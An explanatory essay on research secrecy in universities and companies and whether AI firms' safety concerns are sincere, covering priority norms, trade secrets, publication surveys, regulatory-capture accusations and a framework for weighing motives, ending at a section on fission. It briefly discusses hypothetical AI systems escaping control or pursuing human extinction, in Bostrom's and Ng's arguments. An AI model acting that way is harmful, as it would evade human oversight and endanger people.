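# Publishing and secrecy in university and company research, and whether companies' safety concerns are sincere

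## How universities and companies decide what to publish

Most scientific research takes place in universities and companies, which reward researchers differently. University researchers build the reputations that get them jobs and grants by publishing findings before anyone else. A company earns money from what it knows, so it publishes a finding when that helps the business more than secrecy would. Researchers may also withhold findings because they are dangerous. Physicists held back papers on nuclear fission at the start of the Second World War, and AI companies now keep some models and methods secret, saying that others could misuse them. This secrecy also keeps the knowledge from competitors, so critics question whether safety is the companies' real motive. Judging that criticism requires knowing what universities and companies would publish or withhold if danger were not a consideration.

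### Credit for being first

The usual account of how universities decide what to publish goes back to the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *A Note on Science and Democracy* (1942), he described four norms that scientists teach one another and enforce by disapproval. Universalism means judging a claim by its evidence and not by who makes it. Disinterestedness means putting the truth of a result ahead of one's private stake in it, and organized scepticism means withholding belief until colleagues have checked the work. The fourth norm, which Merton called "communism" and later writers softened to "communalism", bears most directly on publishing. It means that findings belong to everybody and the discoverer keeps no right over them except recognition. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". The phrase "open science norms" now means in practice that scientists share their findings,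 let others check them, and credit whoever published first.

Recognition is a strong motive for publishing. Merton returned to it in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), a study of three centuries of disputes over who discovered something first, including Newton's dispute with Leibniz over calculus. Some early scientists tried to claim credit without revealing their discoveries. Robert Hooke, for example, published the law of the spring as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. Journals ended this practice, since a claim now counts only if others can read it.

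In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David offer an explanation for why research funders would want to reward the scientist who publishes a result first. A funder cannot tell whether a scientist who found nothing was lazy or unlucky, so paying by the hour invites idleness. Paying for results is better, but a result that someone else has already published adds little, so the reward should go to whoever publishes first. The funder also cannot judge whether a result is any good. Other specialists can, but only if they see it, so scientists have to disclose their findings to be rewarded. The reward is reputation, which leads to posts, grants and prizes. Most scientists would have nothing to live on if only the first to publish were rewarded, so universities pay a steady salary for teaching and let the remaining rewards depend on who published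 first.

On this account, university science and company technology differ in their rules about disclosure, not in their subject or in how basic the work is. A chemist running the same experiment would face different rules on a campus than in a company laboratory. Dasgupta and David also saw a weakness in the priority rule. It rewards scientists for disclosing a finished result, but gives them a strong reason to keep quiet until then. A half-solved problem, or a dataset that could yield three more papers, is worth more to its owner while rivals don't have it.

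### What a company can do with a finding

A company that has found something useful can patent it, keep it as a trade secret, or publish it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it secret.

| Choice | What outsiders learn | Whom the company can stop | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | How the invention works, normally 18 months after filing | Anyone who uses it, even someone who invented it independently | Usually 20 years from filing |
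| Trade secret | Nothing, if it holds | People who steal it or break a promise of confidence, but not a rival who works it out alone or takes the product apart | Until it gets out |
| Publication | Whatever the paper contains | Nobody, though rivals can no longer patent what it describes | For good |

In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent generally loses the right to one, while American law allows a one-year grace period. Companies and universities that want both a paper and a patent therefore delay the paper until they have filed. The same information cannot be both patented and secret, but different parts of a product can be treated differently. A chip maker may patent the circuit, keep the manufacturing recipe secret, and publish the physics.

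Many companies trust secrecy more than patents. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and reported the results in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). In most industries, the laboratories rated secrecy and a head start over competitors as more effective protection than patents, though patents did comparatively well in drugs and medical equipment. One reason is that a patent discloses the method to competitors, and if they use it privately, the owner may never find out. This applies to methods for training AI models, because customers see a model's answers but not how it was trained. A company's proprietary advantage is the lead it holds over rivals because it knows or owns something they do not, and when that something is a training method, secrecy is often the cheapest way to keep the lead.

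### Why companies publish anyway

Companies publish research despite the advantages of secrecy, largely because it helps them hire. The best candidates come from universities, where their standing depends on papers. If an employer forbids them to publish, they gradually lose that standing and, with it, the chance to return to a university. The employer must therefore pay more or settle for other candidates.

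In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern estimated how much pay scientists give up to be able to publish. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who had several job offers and compared the offers made to the same person, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would distort a plain comparison of salaries. The offers that allowed a scientist to publish came with lower pay, by roughly 20 to 25 percent. The sample was small and came from one field in a good job market, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), found that doctoral students differ widely in what they would give up for the right to publish, and that some would give up nothing. Still, employers do talk about the effect, and OpenAI's founders counted openness as a recruiting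 advantage in the company's first months.

The reputation a company gains from papers in good journals also helps a drug company persuade doctors, and helps a young firm convince investors who cannot judge the technology themselves.

Companies also publish to keep access to other people's research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that a company's own research not only produces results but also keeps the company able to understand and use results from outside, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Published science is free to read, but only people who already work near the problem can make use of it. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (with Their Own Money)?* (1990) that companies need to do research to join a network in which scientists trade information. People in such networks expect information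 in return, so a laboratory that attends conferences but never presents its own work soon learns less from others.

Companies also publish as a defence, because once a method is in print, nobody else can claim to have invented it later. A company that wants to keep using a minor invention, but does not think a patent is worth the cost, can publish it to stop a rival from patenting it and demanding fees. IBM ran a periodical for this purpose, the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, from 1958 to 1998.

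None of these reasons obliges a company to publish any particular thing. A few good papers are enough to attract recruits and maintain good relations with outside researchers, and a company can choose papers whose contents competitors could not turn into a product. The balance of reasons for and against publishing can also shift over time. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi studied the scientific papers, patents and stock-market value of listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. After adjusting for differences such as company size, they found that papers per company fell by about a fifth per decade. The part of a company's market value associated with its scientific work also shrank, while the part associated with its patents held steady.

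Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi judged that companies doing the same science but keeping more of it secret was unlikely to be the main reason they published fewer papers. Inventors still drew on science in their patents, so science was still useful, but companies had come to prefer using it to producing it. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), a later paper by Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer, points to a reason: companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when rivals' inventions did. Commercial reasons alone can therefore lead a company to publish less, and they did so in industries where nobody was worried about catastrophe.

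### Academics keep secrets too

Secrecy occurs in universities as well as companies, despite Merton's norms. The sociologist Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, most of them several times over about three and a half years. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff reported that for each of Merton's norms these scientists also recognised an opposite one. They judged claims by who made them, and they defended their own theories stubbornly and thought it useful to do so. They also thought it reasonable to keep work secret until it was ready, because early disclosure invites theft and quarrels over priority. Mitroff called these opposites "counter-norms" and thought that science needed both sets. The study cannot show how common such secrecy was, because it covered only 42 people who worked on one unusual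 project.

In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. They wrote to 3,394 scientists, and 2,167 replied. About 20 percent had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead, and slowing the spread of results they did not like. About 9 percent said they had refused to share results with another university scientist. Delays were more common among scientists who had industry ties or were working toward a commercial product, so some of the delays come from the same commercial motives that companies have.

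University scientists do not always share the data and materials behind their published work. For *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Eric Campbell, David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed geneticists and other life scientists at 100 universities and received 1,849 replies. They asked about requests for data or materials behind published work, where Merton's norm of sharing findings should apply most strongly. Among geneticists who had made such requests, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years, and 28 percent said that a refusal had kept them from confirming a published result.

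The 47 percent figure makes refusals seem more common than they were, because colleagues had turned down only about one request in ten. People also remember being refused better than they remember refusing others, and only 12 percent of geneticists said they had refused anyone. Of those who had, 80 percent cited the effort of complying, 64 percent wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent wanted to protect their own. These motives come from within the credit system, as Dasgupta and David would expect, so secrecy by itself is poor evidence of a commercial motive.

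AI may make this academic secrecy much worse. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained how in a series of posts in September. A mathematician could once mention a promising problem in a talk without losing it, because anyone else who took it up would need months to catch up. AI systems now solve so many problems so fast that good questions have become scarcer than solutions. Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone's work can set off a large AI-powered effort that solves the problem before the original project has matured. It is then safest for mathematicians to tell nobody what they are working on, which Tao warned would reverse centuries of open science. In another passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Tao likened the stock of fruitful open problems to a resource that people are mining without renewing it.

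The posts came in the middle of a dispute. The mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a long-sought result on the equations of fluid flow that week, and that Buckmaster made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI. A day later OpenAI announced a related result, found by an internal model, on the better-known Navier–Stokes equations. Within days 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that the companies' push to use open problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and the people in it.

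Tao's warning is a prediction about incentives. Nobody has yet counted how many mathematicians have gone silent, but the warning fits what the geneticists told Campbell. Tao also partly blamed the companies' publishing habits, because they do not disclose which problems their systems failed to solve or how they reached the solutions they announce. Without knowing about the failures, a mathematician cannot tell which problems are still safe to spend two years on.

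### What AI companies disclose

Figures on openness in AI seem to contradict one another, mostly because they measure different things. The figures that show the least openness concern the models themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, companies built more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, and the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, training duration or number of parameters for several of the largest systems. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and their count is a rough guide to its size. The highest published count has stayed near one trillion for three years. We can infer little from this about how large models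 have become, because the frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, have stopped publishing their counts.

Developers of less advanced models are becoming more open. By Stanford HAI's count, uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, have tripled since 2023. Companies are most secretive about their most valuable models, as we would expect if their motive were commercial. We would expect the same if they were worried about misuse, because the most valuable models are also the most capable, and so presumably the most dangerous in the wrong hands.

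Published AI papers, by contrast, have become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the model recorded whether the text documented seven things another team would need to repeat the work, such as a link to the code, an open dataset, or the hardware used. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

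They then compared papers by academics alone with papers that had at least one company author. Each comparison covered one of the seven items at one conference in one year, and measured which group documented it more often. Company papers led in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. Chance could easily produce that margin, and the totals don't suggest that company authors are more secretive. Academic papers led from 2014 to 2017, but company papers have led since 2018.

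Coakley and colleagues do not take this as proof that companies have become more open. The share of papers with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may now hold back the work closest to their products, and that the work they still present at conferences is close to academic research, with code that no longer gives a competitive advantage. If so, documentation improved because companies stopped publishing the work that was hardest to share. The categories are also loose. A paper with ten university authors and one company employee counts as a company paper, and a link to part of the code counts the same as a link to all of it.

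A more basic problem with counting papers is that much company research never appears in a journal or at a conference. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, relying mainly on OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly literature. OpenAlex leaves out papers that companies put only on their own websites, and it had no papers from Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues collected the missing papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, both manually and with software, but did not do the same for Meta's.

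When credit for each paper is split among its authors' institutions, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. The companies' papers drew more citations, 119,845 against 78,858, or about 78 per paper against 22. OpenAI and Anthropic were widely cited, with just over 60 papers each. A company can therefore gain considerable influence and standing in the field while publishing little. Before credit was split, safety and reliability made up about 18 percent of the companies' papers and 13 percent of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting the subject in print. They wrote mostly about testing and training models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers, against 6 percent of the universities', dealt with risks in use such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medicine and finance, where a finding might reflect badly on a product already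 on sale.

Even these counts leave out a lot. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Much of what outsiders learn about the leading models now comes from these reports. No count can include studies that a manager stopped or that nobody wrote up because the results were unwelcome.

The evidence for that kind of silence comes from other parts of the technology industry, much of it through leaks. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that scientists at technology companies generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval before they publish, as Google's researchers do. Requiring approval lets a company release true findings selectively. As one example, the paper cites a study in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech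 fell after the company banned several important accounts. Facebook had presumably tried other measures over the years, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company about one that failed, which is the same gap Tao complains of in mathematics.

Uneven standards of proof can also bias the published record. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted findings with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance. When Meta and outside academics looked for harmful effects of the company's platforms on the 2020 election, they applied a stricter correction for the number of questions asked. Under that correction, a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform was not statistically significant, though it would have passed the looser test. The stricter correction is good statistical practice, but using it only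 for findings that might hurt the company makes harms harder to establish than benefits.

Four Meta employees later gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality products. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

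## The charge that safety talk protects business, and how to test it

Meta's employees said that their company had hidden harm, but the companies that build the most capable AI models are often accused of exaggerating how dangerous their work is because doing so is good for business. Talk of danger could help a company in three ways. It gives the company a respectable reason to keep its methods secret, it can lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more, and it advertises how powerful the product is. Critics usually make these claims together, but each needs its own evidence, since a company could be guilty of only one.

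### What the critics say

Much of the criticism concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose chief executive Dario Amodei often warns of catastrophe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, has pressed the claim about rules hardest. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens the government into rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily follow them, removing startups and open models as competitors (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026).

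Sacks repeated the charge through 2026. In July he told a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In September Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, with the government's help. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him adding that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ...". In November he said much the same about Amodei's legislative plan.

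The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the argument earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He described heads of AI companies who would earn more from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from new firms and open-source software. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups, the kind of company their firm invests in.

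Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist, is most concerned about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On 22 November 2026 he accused Amodei of having exaggerated AI's dangers for seven years solely to outlaw open models and keep control for himself. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, he was responding to a video of Amodei before a Senate committee in 2023. Amodei had told senators that a developer who controls a model can watch how people use it and cut off a user, but can do neither once the model is freely available.

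Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the Google Brain laboratory, has given the clearest example of safety as an excuse for withholding. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) examined the limits Anthropic put on its model Claude Fable 5. He thought the limits on hacking and biological weapons were well justified. But Anthropic also stopped developers from using the model to build competing language models, and at first it weakened the answers they received without telling them. Ng concluded that the company had used safety arguments "to hinder potential competitors".

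He has also made the claim about advertising. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng (2024) wrote that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the reasoning that anything that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, compared Anthropic's message to announcing a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci discussed the same theme in a *New York Times* essay of December 2026, which Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic*. A rumour had spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of online banking. Amodei called for more regulation that morning, before the paper was out, and Anthropic's shares jumped. The jump cannot show whether investors were responding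 to the warning, the rumoured breakthrough or something else.

LeCun has undercut the claim about advertising. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because it terrifies the public. He also called Amodei "completely deluded". That is hard to reconcile with his accusation seven weeks later that Amodei had been exaggerating all along to outlaw open models, because someone who is deluded believes what he says.

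Most of these critics have money at stake themselves. LeCun now runs an AI company, AMI Labs, and Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which has released open models, as Masnick points out in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). Joe Lonsdale warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry, because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if rules shut out its rivals, though he has other technology investments that such rules might hurt.

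### The replies

Amodei answered the claim about rules in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn reports him as saying that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check this against the text of the bills, so it is a better defence than a declaration of good intentions. But it does not fully answer LeCun, because an exemption for small firms does not help a large company that gives away a model near the frontier, and Anthropic may have most reason to fear competition from such a model.

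In July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to matching the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

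Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He expects very powerful AI within a year or two, but has wanted to begin with laws that only require companies to disclose information. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that lawmaking is so slow that binding rules would then come too late. Someone planning to crush competitors through regulation would probably want stricter rules, but so would someone who sincerely believed catastrophe was two years away, unless he judged that nothing stronger could pass.

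A broader reply is that many people with nothing to sell share the concern. In 2023 Ng said that large companies that did not want to compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Hinton had worked for Google for ten years, so he knew the industry well, but leaving it did not gain him a market. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, warned the US Senate of the risks in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

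Surveys also cover less famous researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites one that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2024 among 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to be given higher priority. In the team's previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38 and 51 percent of 2,778 researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, depending on how the question was worded. About 68 percent of all respondents to that survey nevertheless thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

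For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language-technology researchers some months before ChatGPT came out. Thirty-six percent found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace's team invited in 2023 replied, and worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. Knowing how to build a model also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Still, the results make it hard to argue that companies invented the concern. They don't show whether a particular company needed to withhold a particular method, because nobody asked the researchers about that.

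Some of the warnings are also older than the companies. *High Anx-AI-ety* (2023) recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in the 1950s that thinking machines might lead to our destruction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, dates from 2000, according to the *Written statement* (2023) of its chief executive, Bourgon. Alexander notes that Amodei was debating the subject with the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. That is good evidence that his belief did not begin as a sales pitch, but weaker evidence about what he says now, because he could since have acquired a reason to exaggerate what he already believed.

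A danger can be real even if some people have a motive to exaggerate it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Ng accepts the general point: in his 2024 letter he wrote that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to judge policies on their merits. He made his case on the merits in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* (2023), which he gave to the US Senate. There he allowed that some people who promote such fears are sincere, but he estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century at 1 in 10 million. He got this figure by multiplying three estimates: a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading system would adopt a goal requiring our extinction, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it would then obtain the means.

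Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and its weak point is the assumption that each later step stays unlikely even after the earlier ones have happened. If developers train their systems in similar ways, whatever corrupts one may also corrupt the others that should have stopped it. Still, Ng's estimate differs from the surveyed researchers' by a factor of about a million, and examining anyone's motives can't settle a disagreement of that kind. Ng held the same view in September 2026, when he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking them to win publicity and shape regulation, as Constantin reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

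### When both motives are real

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how moral and commercial interests come to support the same rule. Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without legal competitors. The two groups could support the same law without ever meeting. Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and bootleggers had the money and the incentive to keep the law in place.

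A later example shows how the wording of a rule can reveal the commercial interest behind it. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new American coal plants had to install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups favoured the requirement, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. A plain limit on emissions could have met the environmental aim at lower cost, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

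Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in his 2023 essay, with worried researchers as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers. Yandle's two groups were separate people, but the founder of an AI company may both believe in the danger and profit from the remedy. In that case, it helps to know how self-interest affects belief.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same documents from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded. When people learned their roles before reading the documents, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by about $18,500 on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed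 to settle. When people learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Participants earned a bonus for accurate guesses, so they had little reason to exaggerate, and knowing their side probably changed how they read the evidence.

Psychologists call this self-serving bias. A company head who has it may sincerely conclude that the most dangerous thing to publish is whatever the company least wants to share. Ng's 2024 letter adds a mechanism that works over years, in which people win attention with a mild warning, make a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. Critics are just as exposed to self-serving bias. An investor in startups, for example, has a financial reason to find the case for regulation weak.

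### Judging the effect instead

Others think motive matters much less than the effects of secrecy or openness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this approach in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose several teams are close to building an extremely powerful system that might escape their control. A team with a year's lead can spend some of that year on safety and still finish first. If all the teams publish their methods, the lead shrinks to weeks, and a team that stops to take precautions falls behind one that doesn't. Bostrom therefore worried that openness could make the teams more reckless.

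Bostrom thought openness mostly desirable in the short term and did not conclude that secrecy was best. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and examine its plans and goals. His reasoning still implies that a greedy company could make the world safer by accident if it hides a training method. The weakness in this reasoning is that a lead only gives a company time to be cautious, and the company may just as well use the extra year to work on its next product.

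People who think openness makes technology safer often cite software. Ng told the Senate that some of the most secure programs are open source, because anyone can look for flaws and developers fix them quickly. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, questions how far the comparison with software holds. A software company can often send every user a fix within weeks, but no similar fix can protect the public from convincing fake messages, so publication in that case may help attackers more than defenders. The balance depends on the finding and on how quickly defenders can use it.

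Another argument for openness is that secrecy can concentrate power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, points out that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can hardly get access to the most advanced systems built on them. Sacks has said that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". If it is dangerous for a few companies to have unmatched systems, secrecy adds to that danger even when it reduces another risk and the people practising it are honest.

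### Six questions for each case

Rules should be based mainly on effects. But outsiders usually cannot inspect a method that a company says is too dangerous to share, so the company's motives matter when they decide whether to believe it. Nearly every company has some commercial reason for secrecy, so a useful definition of sincerity has to allow for mixed motives. Here, a company is sincere if it would have made the same choice without any commercial gain from it. Six questions help outsiders judge this.

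| Question | Answer that suggests concern | Answer that suggests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is the withheld part the dangerous part or the part rivals could use? | The company shares commercially useful work and holds back what could hurt people | It holds back what rivals want and releases things at least as dangerous |
| Did the choice cost the company anything? | It gave up sales, time or staff | It gave up nothing, or gained |
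| Do its reasons stay the same in private and when its market position changes? | Internal records match public statements, in good times and bad | The reasons appear when a rival catches up, or differ in private |
| Do informed people with nothing to gain agree? | Independent specialists see the same danger | Only people with a stake in the company see it |
| Did the company accept a narrower measure that would meet the concern? | It took the narrower measure | It held out for one that also hurt rivals |
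| Did the harm occur once the thing was out? | Misuse followed release | Years passed without the predicted harm |

The weight of each answer depends on how much more likely it is if the company is sincere than if it is not. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose a company withholds a valuable training method and says it is dangerous. Suppose also that a sincere company would do this 90 percent of the time, and a company using danger as cover would do it 85 percent of the time, because the method is worth money. The announcement multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 90/85, or about 1.06. This is very little evidence of sincerity, since it would raise a 50 percent chance only to about 51 percent.

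Now suppose the company also delays a finished product by six months to test it, and loses customers to a rival. If 40 percent of sincere companies would do this, compared with 5 percent of the others, the delay multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 8.

| Chance of sincerity at the start | After the company withholds the method | After it also delays the product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 89% |
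| 10% | 11% | 48% |

A sceptic who started out 10 percent confident that the company was sincere should still have doubts, but far fewer. If the company had withheld the method but released the product on time, someone who started at 50 percent would drop only to 40, because on these numbers most sincere companies would not have delayed the product either.

### How each question can mislead

Outsiders can easily misjudge how much a company gave up. The six-month delay might have had another cause, such as a chip shortage or a product that did not work yet. If 30 percent of insincere companies would have delayed for reasons like those, the delay multiplies the odds of sincerity by only 1.3 and raises the probability from 51 to 59 percent instead of 89. A company can also benefit from a sacrifice, since a reputation for caution attracts some employees and customers. And a company may be sincere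 about a precaution that requires no sacrifice.

Asking which part the company withheld works well when the dangerous parts are separate from the useful ones, as in Ng's objection to the limit on Claude Fable 5, but poorly when a single method makes a model both more useful and more dangerous. The two sides may also disagree about what is dangerous. Anthropic argued that helping others advance AI itself was unsafe, and on that view the limit was a safety measure, even though it also held back competitors.

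Private records seem like the best evidence of motive, but they usually reach the public through lawsuits and leaks, and whoever releases them chooses what to release. They may also show that a company had more than one motive. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI, where a policy adviser proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a dangerous arms race. The adviser recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

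Lobbying is easier to observe than private conversation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores contrasted AI companies' warnings with OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. But a company can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is bad. Changes of position over time are also ambiguous. A company's models tend to become more capable as its market share grows, so new secrecy may be a response to either change.

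Informed people with nothing to gain are scarce. The best informed people work for the companies, and outsiders may never have seen what the companies withheld. Ng argued that nonprofits raise money by fighting imagined dangers and that individuals earn speaking fees by raising alarm. Academics would like access to the companies' models, which gives them an interest in calling secrecy unnecessary. Former employees are useful witnesses when they stand to lose something by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company although, by Alexander's account, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Taking that risk shows that he was sincere, but he could still be mistaken, and we learn little from it about the company he left.

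People rarely agree on whether a narrower measure would meet the concern. Sacks proposed one in September 2026 when he told the companies to slow down by themselves, without new rules. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, and a competitor may still create the danger it fears. Even a sincere company would therefore ask for rules that bind everyone, so asking for them does not prove capture, though Sacks suggested it does. The specific rules a company asks for are better evidence of its motives, as with the coal plants. A company may also accept a narrower measure because the measure is too weak to matter.

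The easiest question to ask in hindsight is whether harm followed, but the answer is the weakest evidence of motive, because a sincere warning can be wrong and a cynical one can come true by luck. If nothing bad happened, the danger may have been imaginary, or the delay may have given others time to prepare. Some harms also leave little evidence, such as a persuasive lie that nobody traces to a machine. The question is most useful when someone else publishes the same finding soon afterwards without precautions, because the result partly shows what would have happened without them.

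## Physicists withhold fission papers, 1939 to 1945

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a discovery out of the journals because they thought it could lead to a bomb. They had no company behind them, and their profession gave credit to whoever published first. Commercial motives were therefore less likely here than in most cases of secrecy, but patents and rivalry still played a part.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons striking uranium turned some of it into a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing energy, a process called nuclear fission. If each split also released new neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

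### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

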